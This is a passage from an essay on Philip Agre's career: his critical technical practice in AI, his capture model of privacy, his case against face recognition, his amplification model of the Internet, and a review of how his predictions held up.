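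So he proposed that researchers treat a technical impasse as something to interpret. Some impasses are superficial, but others come from a deep confusion in the field's ideas. A researcher who meets a proposal that seems to misunderstand people should first work out what trouble the misunderstanding would cause in practice, then check whether anyone has run into it. If someone has, the researcher should rethink the idea, build something new and expect a different impasse, rather than announce that AI has failed. Agre's own work had gone somewhat like this. RA's dependence on the names of blocks led him to deictic representation, and Pengi's difficulty in keeping track of a particular bee gave him a new problem to diagnose.

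If nobody has run into the predicted trouble, Agre advises asking why they have overlooked it. Loose wording, a convention of notation or the design of an experiment might be hiding it. This is the weakest part of the method, because he does not mention that the critic might be mistaken and the trouble might not exist. A critic who can always suspect a hidden impasse can never be proved wrong. Agre is more even-handed in a passage of the book that Masís quotes, where he says that a critical technical practice puts all its own concepts and methods "at risk", which should include the critic's.

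Agre found it hardest to stay on constructive terms with people whose ideas he thought wildly mistaken. He thought he had caused much bad will by forcing Heidegger on colleagues who did not want to hear about him. Later he held that a critic should judge a project by how rigorously the people in it work through its difficulties, whether or not the critic shares their beliefs. Anyone who worked this way would need a "split identity" as both designer and critic, as well as a career and a circle of colleagues that made this possible, but no such community existed yet.

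In *Computation and Human Experience*, Agre tried to write for one anyway. He described the book as "actually a work of AI", an intervention in the field by someone who still believed in computer modelling as a way of knowing. He began the manuscript at the University of Chicago, where members of the AI group commented on it, and continued it in San Diego. In January 1996 he still hoped it would be published that year, if he could keep up with the copyediting and drawing the figures.

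The book was delayed partly because Agre was writing for two audiences. Technical readers expect a report on what a machine can do, while philosophers and social scientists expect the written argument to be the work itself. Many of the critics found AI models scandalously bad, and many AI people thought the critics were practically insane. Agre spent "too many years" revising the book to avoid either reaction, and predicted that he would satisfy nobody.

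### Pengi and the battlefield

Other researchers cited the 1987 paper on Pengi extensively, but Agre was wary of taking this as a sign that he had persuaded them. The paper had coincided with the Pentagon's turn to battlefield robots under the Strategic Computing Initiative. ARPA and the AI community soon agreed that they needed "autonomous agents" and "reactive planning". Agre and Chapman took little part in these discussions, and by Agre's account were mostly disruptive when they did. Before long, planning researchers were writing about "uncertain, unpredictable, or changing environments". The term "reactive planning" supports Agre's argument about vocabulary, because it described an alternative to planning as a kind of planning.

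Agre suggested that changes in military thinking might have influenced him and Chapman without their knowledge, or that AI and the military might have been moving in parallel. Brooks, Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling had been working on similar problems. Chapman dates the shift to 1985, when several researchers "independently realized" that activity does not require plans. Their agreement fits either explanation. It would also make sense if the planning programs of the day were failing in ways many people could see for themselves.

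By 1997 Agre considered interactionist AI reasonably well established as one approach within the field. Some people had started to see him, Chapman, Dreyfus, Suchman, Winograd and others as a new establishment. He replied that this "utterly disparate group" had never tried to form a school.

### Leaving AI

Agre was still doing technical work several years after he began teaching communication. In *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997), submitted in August 1996, Agre and Ian Horswill, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, argued that AI needed a fuller account of the environment in which an agent acts. They used "lifeworld" to mean an environment together with the conventions and constant features that agents maintain in it. A simple example would be the habit of putting clean bowls back on top of the stack, which makes the next person's breakfast easier. The paper presents formal tools for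 describing such structures and how they reduce the computing an agent has to do.

In passages that Masís quotes, Agre and Horswill distinguish an agent's "embodiment" from its "embedding". Embodiment covers what follows from having a body, such as limited strength and a single point of view. Embedding covers an agent's place in a larger order, including its customary routes, its habits and its position among other agents. They complained that AI had reduced the environment to a series of choices made while solving a problem. That view works for chess or theorem proving, where the objects are purely formal, but it leaves out most of what helps someone in a kitchen. They also rejected the idea that agents in a familiar world merely react, writing that people do think, but against a background reliable enough to spare them most of the work.

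Agre explained his departure from AI differently at different times. In his 1994 article *Net Presence*, he said he had decided during his doctorate that the social aspects of computing interested him more than the technical ones. He called the change of field a "painful process" that took him from "semi-nonconformist computer person to a semi-outsider social scientist". When he introduced himself to an academic mailing list in January 1996, he put more weight on AI's concepts, which he said were so strongly geared to the individual mind that they made it hard to think about anyone's involvement with the world. He gave the plainest reason in his 1997 memoir, where he said he felt he had said everything he "had to say through the medium of computer programs".

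Agre gave his harshest account in a message to his mailing list on 12 July 2000, which Masís quotes. He recalled that as a student he had depended on AI people for any hope of a job after graduation, yet "day by day, AI started to seem insane". He added that he had a habit of getting trapped inside things that seem insane.

These accounts are compatible, but they emphasise different things. The fear of not finding work hardly appears in the earlier versions. Agre said in the memoir that he would leave out his emotional investment in AI and would not pose as a hero misunderstood by the learned, so the message of 2000 may supply some of what he had held back. He gave up trying to change the field by building programs, but he remained interested in its ideas. His list of publications includes a chapter from 2002 on "the practical logic of computer work" and an article from 2003 on Simon's theory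 of complex systems.

### Later uses of the essay

Some of Agre's ideas about activity are now familiar in cognitive science. On his website Meaningness, Chapman quotes the opening of a 2015 survey, "How Embodied Is Cognition?", and remarks that he and Agre wrote "a practically identical paper in 1986". The survey still presents the importance of the body and its surroundings as a challenge to the traditional view, so the argument was unsettled after three decades.

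People have read the memoir as both testimony and philosophy. *Insiders' Critiques of AI Methods*, a reading list on the computer science website of the University of Texas at El Paso, includes it among papers on the limitations of AI, most of them by former researchers explaining why they left. The list also includes Brooks's "Intelligence Without Reason" and Drew McDermott's paper on common pitfalls in AI research. Agre's essay fits slightly oddly there, because it tried to explain how someone could stay in AI and improve it.

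In December 2025, Masís posted a preprint that again presented critical technical practice to computer scientists. In his 2014 article, he had called the demand that researchers recognise the philosophical metaphors in their work Agre's most important insight. But that article examined Pengi, a system then 27 years old. Agre had asked researchers to predict where a mistaken idea about people would cause technical trouble, look for the trouble and then try to build something better. Neither the article nor the reading list does this with a newer program.

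## Privacy, institutions and the Internet: the work at San Diego and UCLA

Agre thought AI researchers were wrong to suppose that people act by carrying out sequences of standard actions. In San Diego he studied organisations that restructure work so that people do act this way, because a computer can then track them. He called this "capture". In *Surveillance and capture* (1994), he treated capture and the more familiar idea of surveillance as rival models of threats to privacy.

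### Two models of privacy

The surveillance model comes from experience with secret police, and its best-known image is Big Brother from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The capture model comes from the ordinary practice of designing computer systems for offices, shops and factories. Agre contrasted the two models on five points.

| | Surveillance model | Capture model |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | Sight: someone is watching | Language: a computer parses what people do |
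| Effect on the activity | The watcher stays hidden and leaves it undisturbed | Designers and managers reorganise it |
| Picture of the activity | A private territory, such as the home, that someone invades | A structure put together from a catalogue of parts |
| Organisation | One bureaucracy with central files | Many separate organisations with their own systems |
| Aim | Political control by a state | Fitting the activity to a formal description |

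Agre used "capture" in both of its computing senses. A shop's computer captures a sale when it takes in the data. A database design captures the difference between a sale and a loan when it represents them differently. A system can record only the differences its designers have provided for.

The same system can fit both models. A supermarket's tills reorganise the cashiers' work, and a manager can also use the records to watch the cashiers. Agre worried that people who know only the surveillance model will judge a system by Orwell's standard and find it harmless because no secret police are behind it.

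### Grammars of action

To track an activity, a computer needs what Agre called a grammar of action, which is a fixed set of unit actions and rules for combining them. The grammar of a toll motorway is very simple. Drivers enter, travel along one or more stretches of road, and leave. Fences and traffic laws make any other kind of trip difficult, so a card issued at the entrance is enough to work out the toll.

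One of Agre's workplace examples is the system that waiters in large restaurants use to send orders to the kitchen and keep track of bills. He divided capture into five stages, which in a restaurant might go like this:

1. **Analysis.** Someone studies the waiters' work and picks out its basic units, such as opening a bill, ordering a dish, cancelling a dish and taking payment.
2. **Articulation.** Someone works out how the units can fit together. A waiter must open a bill before ordering anything, for instance, and cannot close it until the customer has paid.
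3. **Imposition.** The restaurant gets the waiters to work this way. It can do so by giving instructions, or by having the kitchen cook only what arrives through the system.
4. **Instrumentation.** The restaurant installs touch screens and card readers that record each action as it happens. This may coincide with imposition or come years later. The waiters then begin to arrange their work around the machines.
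5. **Elaboration.** The restaurant stores the records and finds uses for them, such as comparing waiters' sales, looking for errors or deciding how much fish to buy.

The surveillance model leaves out imposition. A hidden camera could film the old way of waiting at tables, but the computer can follow the work only after the restaurant has changed it. Agre thought designers easily forget this and come to believe they discovered the grammar in the work. He had made a similar complaint about planning, but the waiters' work does partly consist of standard units, because somebody reorganized it that way.

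A grammar of action still leaves people some freedom. The engineer Frederick Taylor, who timed factory workers in the early twentieth century, wanted to prescribe the one best sequence of movements for each job. A grammar of action permits many sequences, as English grammar permits many sentences. Managers can therefore give employees more discretion while tracking them more closely. Employees can also work around the system. A busy waiter may enter several orders together later, which leaves the records orderly but inaccurate.

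Agre offered an economic reason for the spread of capture. Detailed records make it cheaper to measure a piece of work, set a price on it and buy it from someone else. Each organisation therefore has its own motive to track activities, even without a plan to control society. The explanation is plausible, but Agre relied on other people's reports of systems in many industries, which cannot show how often reorganising work this way succeeds or how much money it saves.

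He returned to the capture model when designers began building mobile devices that respond to their surroundings. In *Changing Places*, Agre (2001) warned that devices that depart from this model face difficult trade-offs. Suppose a phone is meant to stay silent during meetings. If its owner records every meeting in a calendar, the phone can simply check the calendar, but the owner has had to change a habit. Otherwise the phone has to infer from sound, movement or location that a meeting is taking place, and it will sometimes be wrong.

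### Records without names

In 1997 Agre and Marc Rotenberg, a lawyer who directed the Electronic Privacy Information Center in Washington, published the essay collection *Technology and Privacy*. Agre wrote its first chapter, "Beyond the mirror world". The title alludes to the computer scientist David Gelernter's idea of software that would reflect a hospital or a whole city in real time. Agre objected to the mirror metaphor, partly because it hides the work of reorganising an activity so that a computer can represent it. The metaphor also encourages designers to assume that a record of what someone did must identify the person who did it.

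Cryptography had made that assumption unnecessary. A toll system, for example, can check that a driver has paid without learning the driver's name. On this argument, an organisation can track an activity and leave the people in it anonymous, so people don't have to choose between using computers and keeping their privacy, even though the capture model might suggest that they do. In *Real-Time Politics*, Agre (2002) cited the collection when he described such techniques as "one social choice among many". An organisation that profits from knowing who its customers are has little reason to adopt them unless the law or its customers demand it.

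### Face recognition

A face-recognition camera works without anyone changing how they walk down a street, so in this respect it fits the surveillance model better than the capture model. But Agre also expected shops, employers and police forces to run their own systems and exchange the results, which is closer to capture.

Agre wrote "Your Face Is Not a Bar Code" in 2001, the year the public learned that a face recognition system had compared fans at the Super Bowl, without their knowledge, with a database of alleged criminals. Tampa had also installed face recognition in its nightlife district, Ybor City. The magazine Whole Earth printed a shortened version of the essay that winter. Agre called for a ban on automatic face recognition in public places, including shopping centres. He accepted it for controlling access to things like nuclear materials, and he thought police could reasonably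 compare an arrested person's photograph with those of people arrested before.

His main argument was that organisations that connect their systems can track a person from place to place, even before any of them has identified the person. Criminals could use the information to learn a victim's habits. People might also stay away from a protest or a private political meeting if they thought powerful opponents would find out. Face recognition suits tracking unusually well because it needs no cooperation, whereas a fingerprint reader works only when someone puts a finger on it. People cannot learn from a sign about cameras what the cameras can do or what will happen to the images, and few people can avoid every government office, station and supermarket.

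Agre also argued that the systems would make mistakes, and more of them as databases grew. If a system wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, a passer-by has about one chance in a thousand of a false match against a database of a thousand faces, and about one in ten against a database of a hundred thousand. Better technology weakens this argument but strengthens the one about tracking, because a more accurate system can follow people better.

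Agre answered about a dozen objections, including the claim that nobody can expect privacy in a public place. On this view, if an acquaintance may notice someone in the park and mention it to a friend, a camera may do the same. Agre agreed that a general right to privacy in public would be unreasonable, but he wanted a narrower right against certain kinds of tracking by machine. People cannot easily pass on a face they have seen, which is why the police need trained artists to get a picture from a witness. Witnesses who see the same stranger in different places can rarely connect their sightings. A machine, however, turns the face into data that other machines can store, compare and combine, continuously and at little cost.

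This answers the comparison with an acquaintance well, but it does not settle whether a ban is better than strict rules about who may search for whom. Agre preferred a ban because he expected rules to weaken. He thought that once a system for finding wanted criminals was running, its owners would add missing children, people with unpaid parking tickets, parents behind on child support and many others, often for reasons that sounded sensible.

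### The Internet and institutions

In the 1990s many writers described the Internet as a separate place, "cyberspace", with its own rules. *Yesterday's tomorrow* (Agre, 1998), an essay for the *Times Literary Supplement*, began with a case that depended on this idea. A young man had e-mailed sixty Asian-American students, threatening to hunt them down and kill them. At his trial an expert witness called the message "a classic flame", meaning an ordinary online insult that no reasonable person would find threatening. The jury could not agree, and the prosecutor won a conviction at a second trial only after producing more evidence that the man meant harm.

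Agre traced the idea of cyberspace to an older American habit of imagining an empty land where people can found ideal communities. He found the same habit in a legal theory by David Johnson and David Post, which proposed treating cyberspace as a separate jurisdiction. Its communities would make their own rules, and anyone who disliked one community's rules could move to another. Agre replied that members of these communities also live somewhere else, so someone who slanders a neighbour in an online community with weak laws damages the neighbour's reputation at home too. He also asked where the border of cyberspace would run once cars and kitchen appliances were on the Internet.

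By then Agre was more interested in institutions such as banking, the family and contract law, which are lasting arrangements that give people roles, rules and ways of dealing with one another. In his "digestion model", people in an institution take up the parts of a technology that help them do more of what they already do. This can upset the balance among them and so change the institution, usually slowly. Many people expected instead that the Internet would sweep institutions away, as a new company can drive an old one out of business.

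He developed the idea in *Real-Time Politics*, where he examined ten common beliefs about the Internet and democracy. One was that citizens would vote directly on laws over the network and no longer need parties or legislatures. Agre replied that, besides carrying messages between voters and government, parties combine many opinions into a programme and negotiate with people who want something else, and that a network does not do this.

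His own view, which he called the amplification model, was that "The Internet changes nothing on its own, but it can amplify existing forces". By "forces" he meant the combined effect of what institutions lead many people to do. Activists in Berkeley, for instance, had long tried to keep central lists of political events on paper. The volunteers who answered the telephones kept burning out, so the engineer Lee Felsenstein, one of the inventors of the personal computer, worked on machines to do the job.

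American elections show why amplification can be hard to predict. Cheaper opinion research helps candidates compete more precisely for voters in the middle, which should make elections closer. But the same research also helps parties redraw districts so that one side is sure to win. Agre judged that redistricting had the larger effect on elections to Congress, where few seats were competitive.

He distinguished this from the "reinforcement model", which he found in earlier studies of computers and politics. James Danziger and colleagues had concluded in 1982 that computers in American local governments tended to leave power with the groups that already had it. Agre did not dispute the finding, but he thought asking only whether power had shifted between groups would miss many smaller changes, some of which might matter later.

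The amplification model is more useful for guiding research than for forecasting. A researcher who follows it finds out what people in an institution were already trying to do. But since the Internet strengthens many conflicting forces at once, almost any outcome fits the model, and Agre admitted that nobody had enough information to add the effects up. The model is also less helpful with institutions that hardly existed in 2002, such as the social networks where much political argument now takes place.

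### The Network Observer and Red Rock Eater

Agre also wrote for people outside universities. From January 1994 to July 1996 he published *The Network Observer*, a monthly online newsletter with essays on computing and politics, practical advice and recommended reading. The librarian Karen Coyle remembers a piece he wrote in 1994 about a meeting of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. Her talk there, "Access, not Just Wires", was about what was driving the development of the Internet. His response also discussed the lack of humanity online, but it annoyed her at the time because her talk had made him think about gender, which was not her subject.

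The Red Rock Eater News Service was less regular and lasted longer. Agre used this mailing list to send subscribers whatever he thought they should see, including news, announcements, other people's articles and his own drafts. In October 2000 he sent out *The Market Logic of Information*, a 4,400-word draft paper. Michael Travers, a fellow student at MIT who writes the blog Omniorthogonal, called these publications a forerunner of blogging. One person chose the material, commented on it and sent it to readers without a publisher. Howard Rheingold, who wrote about online communities, reviewed the list for Whole Earth in 2000 and put Agre "at the top of technology critics who understand and appreciate the subject".

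Much of what Agre sent out was for students. He wrote a guide of about ten pages for undergraduates considering a doctorate, at first for his own department, and extended it as readers in other fields sent comments. In another guide, on how to become a leader in a profession, he advised students to pick a question that is just starting to matter, ask people what they think about it, combine their answers into something coherent, make that widely known and then start again with a new question. He thought this was also the best way to get a job. Other guides dealt with looking after a visiting speaker, writing political appeals for the Internet, and helping someone use a computer without making them feel stupid. He said he had learned most of what he knew about helping computer users from teachers of young children. Subscribers also received his course outlines, a bibliography of more than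 500 books on religious conservatism in the United States, and a list of nearly every book that had interested him since 1989.

### How well did Agre predict the Internet?

The headline of the Washington Post's 2021 profile credited Agre with predicting "the dark side of the Internet" thirty years earlier. This is partly right. *Surveillance and capture* is mostly about systems that organisations were already using or designing in 1994, many of them in workplaces, but its central idea fits later websites well. A social network gives its users a small set of actions, such as "like", "share" and "follow", and records each one. Many separate companies collect such records, as one would expect from the capture model. However, this fit does not make the paper a forecast, and it contains little about the advertising that pays for most online tracking.

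*Yesterday's tomorrow* is more specific about tracking. Agre complained in 1998 that people using the Web could not see what information their browsers exchanged with a site. This problem already existed when he wrote, and it has lasted. In April 2025 Google kept third-party cookies in its Chrome browser and dropped its plan to show users a new prompt about them. These small files let an advertising company recognise the same browser on many different sites.

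In his 2001 essay on face recognition, Agre predicted that the technology would become much cheaper over the next two decades and spread everywhere unless people acted against it. This looked doubtful at first, because the Tampa police gave up their system after a free two-year trial in which it identified no wanted people. Agre had expected cheaper cameras, computers and databases to be enough, but the technology spread widely only after neural networks made it far more accurate in the 2010s.

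By 2025 Agre looked closer to being right. The Nation's *The Weekend Read* (2025) described an American police department that was considering giving a company more than two million mugshots in return for free use of its face recognition program. Agre had accepted that the police might search such photographs themselves. He had not mentioned trading them, but the proposed trade fits his warning that databases come to be used beyond their original purpose. Residents and local officials objected, so the technology did not spread as automatically as his essay might suggest.

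He also predicted that in twenty years the Chinese government would find it feasible to follow everyone's public movements by face recognition. The New York Times reported in 2019 that Chinese authorities were using face recognition to pick out and track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. This confirms the danger he had in mind, but doesn't show that the government can follow the whole population. Chinese rules in force since June 2025 require prominent signs where face recognition is used in public places, but Agre had argued in 2001 that signs were not enough.

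### Departure from UCLA

Agre left UCLA in 2009, according to Wikipedia's *Philip Agre*. Police opened a missing-person case that October and found him safe in January 2010. He has not returned to public life.
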